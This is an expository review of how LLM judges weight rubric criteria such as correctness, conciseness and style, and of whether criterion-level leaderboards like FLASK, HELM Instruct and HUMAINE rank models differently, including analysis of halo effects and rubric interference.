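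The planted faults are better evidence, because the researchers changed the answers themselves, but some changes were much larger than others. In one example, a user wanted a chatbot that could answer questions from CSV and PDF files. The wrong version of the long answer changed only one line, which now advised the user to make sure that the data was not normalised. The sarcastic version was sarcastic throughout. A judge may take off more points for pervasive sarcasm than for one false line, even if it gives correctness more weight than tone. It may also have missed the error. And because the prompt asked for a friendly tone, the rubric required the judge to mark down sarcasm.

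The low weight of conciseness is the best-supported conclusion that Feuer and colleagues drew about these judges, and has much better support than their claim that style outweighs correctness. The prompt listed conciseness as a criterion, with a note under both correctness and conciseness that short answers typically score higher. Shortening the answers still lowered the model's score by 63%. The rewrites removed tips, commentary and code comments, so some of the drop probably reflects completeness, but that would mean completeness counted for far more than conciseness. The correlations also suggest that conciseness had little weight.

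### Implicit weights in newer judges

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, measured implicit weights in a way that avoids several of these problems. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. Each attribute had its own call, in both orders of the answers, which took 182.7 million calls in total. For each judge, they then fitted the formula

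P(the judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇),

where dₖ records which answer has more of attribute k, b is a constant, and σ is the curve that turns any number into a probability. Because the fit includes all the attributes at once, style gets credit only for verdicts that the other attributes don't already predict.

On a scale where the average attribute has an importance of 1, harmfulness scored 5.4, correctness of the final answer 3.9, and keeping to the user's constraints 2.5. Conciseness scored 1.3, verbosity 0.8 and formatting 0.4. Substance generally counted more than style with these judges. It isn't clear whether the contrast with the Arena-Hard experiment comes from using judges newer than those of 2024, from the different method, or from including some data from benchmarks designed to test correctness.

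The averages also hide large differences between judges. When Cao and colleagues fitted every judge to the same set of attribute judgments, Mistral-24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Each judge's weights were stable. Weights fitted to two halves of the data had a correlation of at least 0.91 for the same judge, compared with an average of 0.61 between different judges. Replacing the judge can therefore change the weights even if the rubric stays the same.

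A heavily weighted criterion affects a ranking only if the answers differ on it. The judges found a consistent difference in harmfulness in about 13% of pairs, and in verbosity in about 65%. Multiplying weight by frequency gives roughly 0.7 for harmfulness and 0.5 for verbosity, so the two may have had similar influence over the whole collection, even though harmfulness has nearly seven times the weight. On a benchmark with few risky requests, verbosity could easily matter more.

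The fitted weights are approximate. Many of the 87 attributes overlap, as factual accuracy and logical validity do, and the fit can shift weight from one to another without predicting the verdicts any worse. The formula also gives creativity the same weight for a poem as for a tax question, though a judge may not. It predicted about 82% of verdicts, so judges may sometimes combine criteria in more complicated ways or depart from their own criterion scores.

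Cao and colleagues also tested whether a rubric can change the weights. For four judges, they picked the six attributes that best predicted the preferred answers in each dataset. They tried listing these six as criteria in the judge prompt, and separately tried combining the judge's verdicts on each attribute using fitted weights. Listing the criteria raised agreement with the preferred answers by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and the fitted weights raised it by 2.5 to 4.8. Listing the criteria also moved the implicit weights of three judges closer to the target. It moved those of the smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, further away, even though that judge's verdicts improved.

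Which answers are preferred depends on where the preferences come from. In Nectar, a dataset with preferences from AI models, the more verbose answer was preferred 79% of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, which takes its labels from benchmarks, it was preferred only 27% of the time. Weights that suit one dataset would do badly on the other, so an evaluator has to decide which preferences the leaderboard should represent.

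### Weighting criteria by importance for each request

One set of weights can't suit every request, and writing weights by hand for hundreds of checklists is slow. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model work out the weights for each request. They want to address the problem that minor items can together outweigh an essential one. Suppose a checklist for a question about the capital of France gives equal weight to a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. A model that only answers "Paris" scores one third, while a model that names the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing scores two thirds.

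Instead of asking for numbers, Yang and colleagues show the weighting model two criteria at a time and ask which is more important for this request. The model compares each pair twice, in both orders. They enter the results in a table, where the entry for criterion i against criterion j is α if i won both times, 1/α if it lost both times, and 1 otherwise. The number α is a fixed ratio above 1. With α = 3, the table for the Paris question is

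| | Correct capital | Heading | Friendly closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct capital | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the positive numbers that keep their proportions when multiplied by the table. Here they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins 0.6 to 0.4.

Comparisons can contradict each other, for example if the model ranks accuracy above tone, tone above length, and length above accuracy. Yang and colleagues measure this with (λ − K)/(K − 1), where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue. The result is zero when the weights reproduce every comparison exactly, and it grows as the comparisons conflict more. If the conflict is too large, the model is shown its earlier answers and reasons and compares all the pairs again. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.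 A checklist with ten criteria takes 90 calls per round, but the evaluator needs to compute the weights only once per request and then applies them to every chat model's answer.

The next table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer on six benchmarks. All the methods used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they differed only in the weights, which GPT-4.1 supplied.

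| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights requested directly | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

The gains over equal weights range from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points (1.64% to 5.79% in relative terms). Asking GPT-4.1 for the weights directly helped less, and was worse than equal weights on two benchmarks. A simpler method that only reduces the weight of overlapping criteria came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of the pairwise method, so part of the benefit may come from not counting the same quality twice. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may slightly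 inflate their results, though accuracy changed little for any α of 2 or more.

With a fixed ratio, enough minor items can still outweigh the most important one. If the checklist for the Paris question had four minor items instead of two, α = 3 would give the correct capital a weight of 3/7 and the minor items a combined weight of 4/7. An answer that got the capital wrong and everything else right would win again. A priority rule would prevent this however long the checklist was.

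Weights also affect models that developers train on the scores. Qwen2.5-3B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 25.9% before training to 27.6% with equal weights in the reward and 31.7% with importance weights. Qwen3-4B started at 73.5% and reached 74.5% with equal weights and 76.5% with importance weights. Arena-Hard's own judge also weights criteria implicitly, so these gains show only that it chose the trained models' answers more often.

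In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, an overlapping team (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting criteria by how sure the judge is. They describe an anxious user who asks how to handle an interview. One answer is warm and practical, and the other is correct but curt. The judge wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, and that answer wins by four criteria to three. To catch such cases, they give the judge each criterion in six wordings. If the verdicts split, the criterion counts for less, by an amount they calibrate on about 2,000 judgments with known answers. They report better accuracy than equal weights across five benchmarks.

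Weighting criteria by the judge's certainty can give an important criterion little weight. Tone is hard to judge, so this method tends to shrink its weight, but it may be one of the most important criteria for an anxious user. The weights also depend on the answer, so two answers to the same request can be scored with different weights. Suppose one answer meets the first two of three criteria and another meets only the first. If the judge is unsure about the first answer's two passes (weight 0.1 each) and sure about its failure (weight 1), that answer scores 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. If the judge is sure about the second answer's pass and unsure about its two failures, that answer scores 1/1.2, or 0.83. The second answer wins even though it does worse on one criterion and no better on the others, which could never happen if both answers were scored with the same positive weights.

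## How rankings differ from one criterion to the next

Some leaderboards publish separate results for each criterion. Readers can then see how often one model beats another on some criteria but loses to it on others. In such cases, changing the criteria's weights could reverse the two models' order. On two early leaderboards of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 was the strongest model overall but not on every criterion. On a 2026 leaderboard of 51 models, none of the three highest-ranked models came first on any single criterion.

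### Five criteria that are easy to confuse

Judge prompts define their criteria differently, if at all, but the usual meanings are distinct. An answer is helpful if it gets the user closer to what they wanted, and relevant if its content bears on the request. It is complete if it covers everything the request calls for in enough detail, and concise if it contains nothing else. Creativity usually has two parts, novelty and appropriateness. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) requires both, because a novel idea is not useful if it doesn't fit the request.

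Suppose a guest has ten minutes to get red wine out of a wool jumper and asks a chat model for help. Each of these answers does well on one criterion and badly on another.

| Answer | High on | Low on |
|---|---|---|
| "Wool is delicate, and the right treatment depends on the age of the stain." | relevance | helpfulness |
| "Blot it and rinse with cold water." | conciseness | completeness |
| The full method from blotting to drying, with three paragraphs on how mills treat wool | completeness | conciseness |
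| A detailed guide to every safe method, most of which take hours | completeness | helpfulness |
| The standard advice about cold water and mild soap | helpfulness | creativity |
| "Pour on more wine until the whole jumper is burgundy." | novelty | helpfulness |

A judge that defines creativity as originality alone should rate the last answer highly, but one using the two-part definition should reject it because it doesn't get the wine out, which is what the guest wanted.

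### Early leaderboards with separate columns

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, February 2024) scored four models on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. It illustrates the need for separate scores with two answers to a question about smelly gym shoes. One suggests, in two sentences, washing the shoes or using a deodoriser. The other gives seven tips with explanations, including using baking soda and leaving the shoes in the freezer overnight. A reader could reasonably prefer either answer, and a single vote wouldn't show why.

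The requests came from seven collections, with at most 100 from each. The evaluators were two groups of paid raters, from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Scale, and two LLM judges, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They scored each answer on one criterion at a time, choosing from five options worth 1 to 5 points. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1.3 and Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta, so both LLM judges were also among the models being ranked.

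Four evaluators scored the models on five criteria, and GPT-4 came first in 10 of the 20 resulting rankings. It was strongest on helpfulness and completeness. Claude v1.3 had the highest average for understandability and for harmlessness, though its lead was often narrow. A clear win was especially difficult on understandability because both judges gave most answers full marks. Conciseness scores were lower, which left more room for differences. But the evaluators agreed less about conciseness and understandability than about the other three criteria, so the top model on a criterion can depend on the evaluator.

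Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, had already divided quality more finely, into twelve skills under four headings:

- Logical thinking: robustness, correctness and efficiency.
- Background knowledge: factuality and commonsense understanding.
- Problem handling: comprehension, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition, which means recognising what the model doesn't know or can't do.
- User alignment: conciseness, readability and harmlessness.

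FLASK scores creativity as part of insightfulness, which also covers original and novel answers. Ye and colleagues collected 1,740 requests and had GPT-4 pick the three skills that mattered most for each. GPT-4 then compared each model's answer with a reference answer, explained its assessment, and scored those three skills from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for seven skills and six of the eight models.

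| Skill | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Bard | Claude | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 2.57 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 4.22 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.59 | 3.90 | 3.76 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Insightfulness | 3.03 | 3.56 | 3.28 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 3.80 |
| Completeness | 3.44 | 3.90 | 3.79 | 3.92 | 4.17 | 4.26 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 3.95 | 4.56 | 3.69 | 4.56 | 4.69 |
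| Readability | 4.65 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Harmlessness | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.90 | 4.80 | 4.92 | 4.86 |

GPT-4, which was marking its own answers, came first on ten of the twelve skills. It missed first place by 0.01 on readability and by 0.06 on harmlessness. The order of the other models changed much more from skill to skill. GPT-3.5 was second for logical correctness and factuality, Claude for completeness, and Llama 2 for insightfulness. Bard came third of the eight models for completeness and last for conciseness. Across all eight models, the completeness and conciseness rankings have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.30.

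Length explains much of that contrast. Across twelve models, average answer length correlated at 0.74 with the completeness score, 0.76 with insightfulness and −0.73 with conciseness, but only 0.15 with logical correctness. A rubric that scores completeness or insightfulness therefore tends to favour models that write long answers, while one that scores conciseness tends to favour models that write short ones.

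Two features of FLASK make its columns harder to compare. GPT-4 scored only three skills per request, so each column covers a different set of requests. Llama 2 may have beaten GPT-3.5 on insightfulness by handling those particular requests better rather than by being more insightful in general. The columns also differ in reliability. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, human raters reached 0.73 for logical correctness but only 0.09 for readability, so GPT-3.5's lead of 0.01 on readability is not meaningful.

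GPT-4's scores agreed somewhat more closely with those of human raters when it scored individual skills (Spearman correlation of 0.68) than when it gave one overall score (0.64).

Every model in these results is long out of date. HELM, the Stanford framework behind HELM Instruct, entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. Later work has tested whether the pattern holds for stronger models and whether judges can rank models on a criterion as subjective as creativity.

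### Creativity in advertising

Bhat and colleagues gave 16 models a brief for each of 100 brands, including Nike and UNICEF. The models had to write an insight about the brand's customers or market in under 10 words, a campaign idea in under 50, or a "wild idea" that no traditional agency would dare to present. Each answer had to be one plain-text sentence with no explanation, which removed most differences in length and formatting.

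The human panel had 678 people, mostly strategists, marketers, copywriters and other advertising practitioners. They made 11,012 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two anonymous answers without any written criteria. DeepSeek Chat came first, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Reasoner, but the models were close in strength. The top model's Bradley–Terry strength was 0.18 and the bottom model's was −0.27, so the top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time.

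The leader also changed with the type of request. GPT-4o ranked first for insights, DeepSeek Chat for ideas, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for wild ideas, though Claude did comparatively poorly on insights. A single column for advertising creativity therefore combines several different rankings.

Three judges then compared the same pairs of answers in both orders, using three prompts. The criteria in the Creative Strategist prompt are that ideas be unique, unexpected and unforgettable. The Surprising Ideas prompt covers only originality and unexpectedness. The third prompt comes from EQ-Bench, a benchmark with a creative-writing test, and has eight criteria, including character, plot, atmosphere and avoiding flowery language. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

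| Judge prompt | Request | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Strategist | Insights | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Ideas | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| | Wild ideas | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Surprising Ideas | Insights | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| | Ideas | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| | Wild ideas | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| EQ-Bench | Insights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| | Ideas | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
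| | Wild ideas | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Bhat and colleagues describe the correlations as typically 0.35 or less, and 16 of the 27 fall in that range. They conclude that nobody should use such judges to select or rank models for creative work.

The correlations depended more on the judge than on the prompt. The average correlation was 0.43 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.23 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the averages for the three prompts all fell between 0.31 and 0.37. The EQ-Bench prompt had the highest average, even though its criteria include plot and character, which hardly apply to a one-sentence advertising idea. This suggests that the judges did not follow the listed criteria closely.

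Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human ranking. Within each type of request, the gap between the best and worst models was usually less than 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance that the best model beats the worst. If the votes were evenly spread, each model had about 460 per type, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A second panel would probably have ranked the models somewhat differently, so even an ideal judge's correlation with the human ranking would have been well below 1. Correlations over 16 models are also imprecise. Only five of the 27 exceed 0.5, roughly the level above which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The experiment gives good reason to distrust these judges' rankings, but it can't establish which of the three rubrics is best.

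### Did the rubric favour o3?

All three judges often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the human panel put it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues suggest that rubrics rewarding clarity, brevity and structure favour models like o3, and recommend that evaluators state their criteria and publish a score for each. The general point is sound. Bard, for example, ranked third on completeness but last on conciseness.

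But the explanation doesn't fit Bhat and colleagues' prompts very well. They draw the link to clarity and structure from results under the Creative Strategist prompt, which tells the judge to favour distinct and surprising ideas. That prompt doesn't mention structure, and it mentions clarity only in asking for an idea with "a clear, defining moment". The order of the models was also broadly similar under the other two prompts. If clarity and structure did help o3, much of the judges' preference for them probably didn't come from the prompts. Bhat and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a proven cause.

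Alternatively, the judges may have found o3 more original than the practitioners did. On a separate set of four general creativity tasks, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube or writing a story about a remote control that rewinds life, GPT-4o gave o3 the highest originality score on three. Across the four tasks, originality scores correlated only weakly with the practitioners' advertising ranking (0.13 to 0.33). The correlation was close to zero for flexibility (the range of different approaches) and elaboration (the amount of development and detail).

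A judge that reads one answer per request misses some aspects of creativity, such as how varied a model's ideas are. Bhat and colleagues had every model answer each brief ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most varied ideas, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the lower-ranked models when practitioners compared single campaign ideas. Despite that rank, Gemini might suit someone who wants a long list of ideas to choose from.

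### Separate columns in 2026

On HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research company Prolific, people compare the models, so its rankings show how results differ between criteria without the influence of an LLM judge's preferences. Each participant picks a topic and sends the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. The participant then picks a winner, or declares a tie, on four dimensions: task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity of interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. Finally, the participant picks an overall winner.

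Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, report results for 28 models from 23,404 participants in the US and UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. Grok-3 was second for task performance but eighth for both communication style and fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium was second for fluidity, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust. The paper is inconsistent about communication style. Its results section ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every dimension, but its discussion says DeepSeek V3 led on style and was fifth for task performance.

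The trust column deserves the least confidence. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Most people chose everyday topics that gave neither model an occasion to behave badly. With so few decisive votes, the top of this column can easily change. In an earlier snapshot of 27 models, reported in Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*, Grok-3 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro on this criterion.

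A model's position can vary widely between leaderboards. Gemini 2.5 Pro also shared first place with three other models in the general text ranking on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in October 2025. It had 1451 points, and the lowest of the other three had 1441. However, Petrova and colleagues found that it ranked only 13th on HELM's technical benchmarks, and advertising practitioners had ranked an earlier preview version low for campaign ideas. These rankings differ in their requests and raters as well as their criteria, so the gap can't be attributed to the criteria alone.

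By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that the top models overall neither finished poorly nor finished first on any dimension. The highest-ranked model to lead a dimension was Claude Fable 5, which led on fluidity and came fourth overall despite middling scores for task performance. A model with even scores can win overall when the models that lead on individual criteria have serious weaknesses elsewhere. If four models each score 5 on a different criterion and 3 on the other three, they each average 3.5, and a fifth model that scores 4 on everything ranks above them all.

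Prolific also found that the longer answer was slightly less likely to win, while an answer that better achieved the user's goal was clearly more likely to win. People in this sample evidently didn't share the strong preference for longer answers that researchers found in judges in 2024.

### One score or several

An overall ranking helps someone who has to choose one model to deploy, because they don't have to decide how much weight to give each criterion. It can also reflect qualities that none of the individual criteria cover. In Prolific's data, a judge gave reasoning models top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, but they ranked in the bottom half of people's preferences. Participants tended to find them careful and clinical and to prefer answers that felt more alive. A leaderboard based only on those three criteria would have ranked the reasoning models above models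 these users preferred.

Separate rankings for each criterion may also add less information than they appear to. Prolific found that a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variation in participants' five ratings. If people's ratings mostly reflect one general impression, the five rankings will largely repeat each other.

With more columns, a model is also more likely to lead at least one by luck. If five equally good models were ranked on twelve unrelated columns, each model would have a 1 − (4/5)¹² chance, or 93%, of leading at least one. Real columns are related, which lowers the figure, but a developer can still advertise a column that its model led by luck. Margins of error are therefore at least as important for individual columns as for overall rankings.

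The main argument for separate columns is that users want different things. Ye and colleagues point out that a small, cheap model may be good enough for casual conversation, while complex reasoning may justify paying for a stronger one. A buyer can't tell from an overall rank which use a model suits. Prolific's participants also decided in different ways. In 42% of decisive votes, the participant preferred the overall winner on nearly every dimension. In 41%, the participant preferred the winner on some dimensions and rated the rest as ties. In the remaining 17%, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one dimension. For the most frequently compared pairs of models, the winner's share of the vote differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between people who decided in different ways.

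A win rate doesn't show these trade-offs because it counts a narrow, reluctant choice the same as a clear one. Participants said they were somewhat less likely to use the winner again after a vote with a trade-off (4.27 out of 5) than after a vote where it won on every criterion (4.52).

Scoring each criterion on a fixed scale can also show how much room models have to improve. Zhang and colleagues note that an Elo rating of 1162 places a model above its rivals but doesn't show how often it invents facts or leaves part of a question unanswered. On their 1-to-5 scale, models of the time scored close to the maximum on understandability but had more room to improve on helpfulness and conciseness. However, evaluators have to use the scale in the same way, and both LLM judges scored conciseness more harshly than people did.

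ImpactBench colours each area from red, where a system consistently undermines some aspect of people's lives, to green, where it consistently supports it. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the display is for parents, teachers and policymakers as well as specialists. Each model also gets a summary similar to a nutrition label.

Evaluators have good reason to publish both an overall ranking and the scores for each criterion. Readers with no particular needs can use the overall ranking, while others can weight the criteria themselves. The overall ranking should be based on both the criterion scores and a direct question to the judge about overall quality, because the results for reasoning models show how much the criterion scores can miss.

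One factor explains most of the variation in the ratings, but Prolific attributes the overlap between criteria partly to a halo effect. The models could therefore differ more from one criterion to the next than their ratings do, so the finding isn't a strong reason to drop the columns for individual criteria.

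## Whether judges keep criteria apart when scoring them

Separate scores for each criterion are useful only if they differ in more than level. Suppose a judge gives model m the score xₘ + cₖ on criterion k, where xₘ is its general opinion of the model and cₖ is how generously it marks that criterion. With weights that add up to 1, the model's total is

xₘ + (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wKcK).

The part in brackets is the same for every model, so the order depends only on xₘ, whatever the weights. Real scores are never quite this uniform, but some judges' scores have come close.

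### Halo, factor collapse and rubric interference

An LLM judge may give an answer a high mark for correctness because it is beautifully written, even if it recommends repotting an orchid in ordinary garden soil, which suffocates the roots. This is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects the scores on separate criteria. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920.

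Rubric interference is a change in the score on one criterion caused by the other criteria in the prompt. For example, a judge might give the orchid answer 2 for correctness when the prompt names only correctness, but 3 when it also names style. Researchers can detect this by changing the criteria in the prompt and comparing the scores, so they don't need to know the right score.

Factor collapse occurs when the scores on supposedly different criteria are so similar across many answers or models that together they give little more information than one score would. Halo can cause this, but so can real differences between models, since a model that knows more about orchids may also explain them better and leave less out. Human ratings can overlap just as much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and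 overall helpfulness in the human labels of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chat answers.

A high correlation therefore can't prove that a judge has mixed up its criteria. Suppose two qualities each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of ρ, and the judge adds the same general impression, with variance h and unrelated to either quality, to both scores. The correlation between the scores becomes

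(ρ + h) / (1 + h).

With ρ = 0.3 and h = 1, the correlation between the scores is 0.65. A judge with no halo effect would produce the same correlation if the qualities themselves were correlated at 0.65. Researchers need other evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as the judge's scores for answers that were given a fault on only one criterion.

### Near-identical rankings on Arena-Hard

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looked for factor collapse on Arena-Hard-Auto. The study used the same five criteria as the 2024 experiments on style and substance: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. In a single call, the judge compared a model's answer with the baseline's on each criterion, considered how much each criterion should count for that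 request, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted all six verdicts to a 1–5 scale.

Feuer and colleagues then ranked the models on each criterion. Averaged over the four judges, the Spearman correlation between the rankings was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Factor analysis of a second group of models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, also showed heavy overlap between the criteria, with a similar pattern for all four judges. They conclude that the criteria are almost interchangeable, which undermines any claim that the benchmark measures five different things.

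The choice of models probably added to the overlap, as in the 2024 experiments. The group with correlations above 0.93 ranged from the very weak OPT-125M to a version of GPT-4, so rankings on different criteria would largely agree even without a halo effect.

A correlation of 0.93 also allows more disagreement than it seems to. If five pairs of neighbours among the 11 non-baseline models swapped places between two criteria, including the models in first and second place, ten of the 11 would have moved, but the Spearman correlation would still be 0.95. Criteria that give similar rankings overall can therefore disagree about which of two close models is better.

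### Does the overall verdict follow from the criterion scores?

If a judge follows its rubric, its overall verdict should follow from its scores on the criteria. Feuer and colleagues call the degree to which it does so schematic adherence. They predict the overall score o of each judgment from its five criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε.

The β values are the weights that fit the judgments best, and ε is whatever the criterion scores fail to predict. The share of variance that the formula explains is

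R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²,

where ô is the predicted score and ō the average one. A judge that always applied the same weights would have an R² of 1. To allow for more complicated rules, such as punishing an error more heavily when the answer is also unsafe, the researchers fitted a second formula with squares and products of the criterion scores. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

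| Judge | Explained by the simple formula | Explained with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

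Feuer and colleagues take the unexplained variance as a sign that judges depart from their own rubric. But the prompt told the judge to adjust the weights to each request, while the formula uses the same weights for all requests. Suppose a judge's scores for correctness and style are unrelated and equally spread out, and half the requests are for code and half for stories. If the judge bases its verdict only on correctness for code and only on style for stories, it has followed its instructions, yet the best single formula gives each criterion a weight of one half and leaves half of the variance unexplained. The researchers also define separate weights for clusters of similar requests, which would be a fairer test, but the figures in the table don't use them.

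Missing scores may have added to the problem. When the researchers' program couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores, depending on the setup, and for 33% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety scores. If the program could still read the overall verdict in such a reply, the judge would seem to have ignored its criteria. DeepSeek-R1-32B's figure of about 90% is therefore weak evidence about how that model judges. GPT-4o mini almost never left out a score, so its 26% must have other causes, which could include sensibly weighting the criteria differently from one request to the next.

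### What an Elo score hides

The mismatch between criterion scores and verdicts nearly disappears when the verdicts are converted to Elo scores for a leaderboard. After the conversion, the simple formula explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that this makes the ranking look far more trustworthy than the judgments behind it.

The conversion to Elo scores turns each five-point verdict into a win, a loss or a tie, and counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. It then fits one Bradley–Terry strength per model. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons gets the same Elo score whether the verdicts followed from the criterion scores the judge gave on every request or on almost none.

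Averaging would hide much of the mismatch even without Elo. If the unexplained part of each verdict is unrelated from one request to the next, averaging over 500 requests divides its standard deviation by √500, or about 22, while the real differences between models remain. This also explains why the criteria can predict single verdicts poorly but still rank the models almost as the overall verdict does. Each group also had only 10 to 12 models, and the formula with squares and products has 21 coefficients, enough to fit any one group's Elo scores perfectly.

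If a judge consistently prefers something that isn't in the rubric, such as bullet points, averaging doesn't remove that preference, and it becomes part of the Elo score. If the preference also raises the scores on every criterion (a halo effect), criterion scores will fit overall scores very closely. A close fit at the level of models therefore doesn't prove that the judge followed the rubric.

### One criterion per call, and the same order of models

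If scores for different criteria overlap because the judge gives them together, scoring each criterion in a separate call should produce different rankings. Feuer and colleagues tested this for correctness, conciseness and style, using two baselines. The models' scores changed greatly, but their order stayed mostly the same.

This is the paper's most important result for a leaderboard. The two methods gave very different scores but nearly the same ranking. However, the test left out completeness and safety, and it used the group of models that runs from OPT-125M to GPT-4, where most gaps are wide. It therefore provides little evidence about whether separate calls would reorder models with similar scores.

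The stable order could mean that the stronger models really were stronger on all three criteria. Or halo may survive in separate calls, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found good evidence that it can. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned as a judge, to score texts on 11 criteria, from grammaticality to overall quality, one at a time.

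The researchers used GPT-4 to add 18 kinds of fault to 1,000 texts, including summaries of news and conversations. Each fault targeted one criterion, and human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each kind of fault should affect. For example, in one conversation, Brian tells Josh that other tablets are better than Apple's. A faulty summary has Brian call Apple the best brand, which contradicts the conversation but is grammatical. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a five-point scale.

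| Planted fault | Non-contradiction | Grammaticality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting fact | 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.22 | 3.65 | 0.61 |
| Deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Adding a false statement to a text lowered its grammar score by 2.78 points, three quarters as much as it lowered the score for contradicting the source. GPT-3.5 did separate the criteria to some extent, since spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score most, but removing a sentence barely changed its informativeness score. GPT-4 was better at lowering the score for the intended criterion, but it also lowered the scores for the other criteria more.

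Telling the judges to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. They still reacted strongly to contradictions and grammatical errors even when the prompt contained no criterion. More detailed definitions made the scores on different criteria somewhat less alike. All three judges date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be very different today.

### Verdicts that change with the rest of the list

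Separate calls do remove rubric interference, since there are no other criteria in the prompt to interfere. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers from Peking University and Tencent measured how much interference joint scoring causes. A judge M without interference would satisfy

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for every conversation c, every criterion r, and any two lists of criteria R and R′ that contain r. The researchers tested this in four ways:

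- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion scored alone with the verdict on it in a list.
- Subsetting compares verdicts from a short list with verdicts from a longer list that includes it.
- Reordering keeps the list and changes the order.
- Noise injection adds criteria that belong to unrelated conversations.

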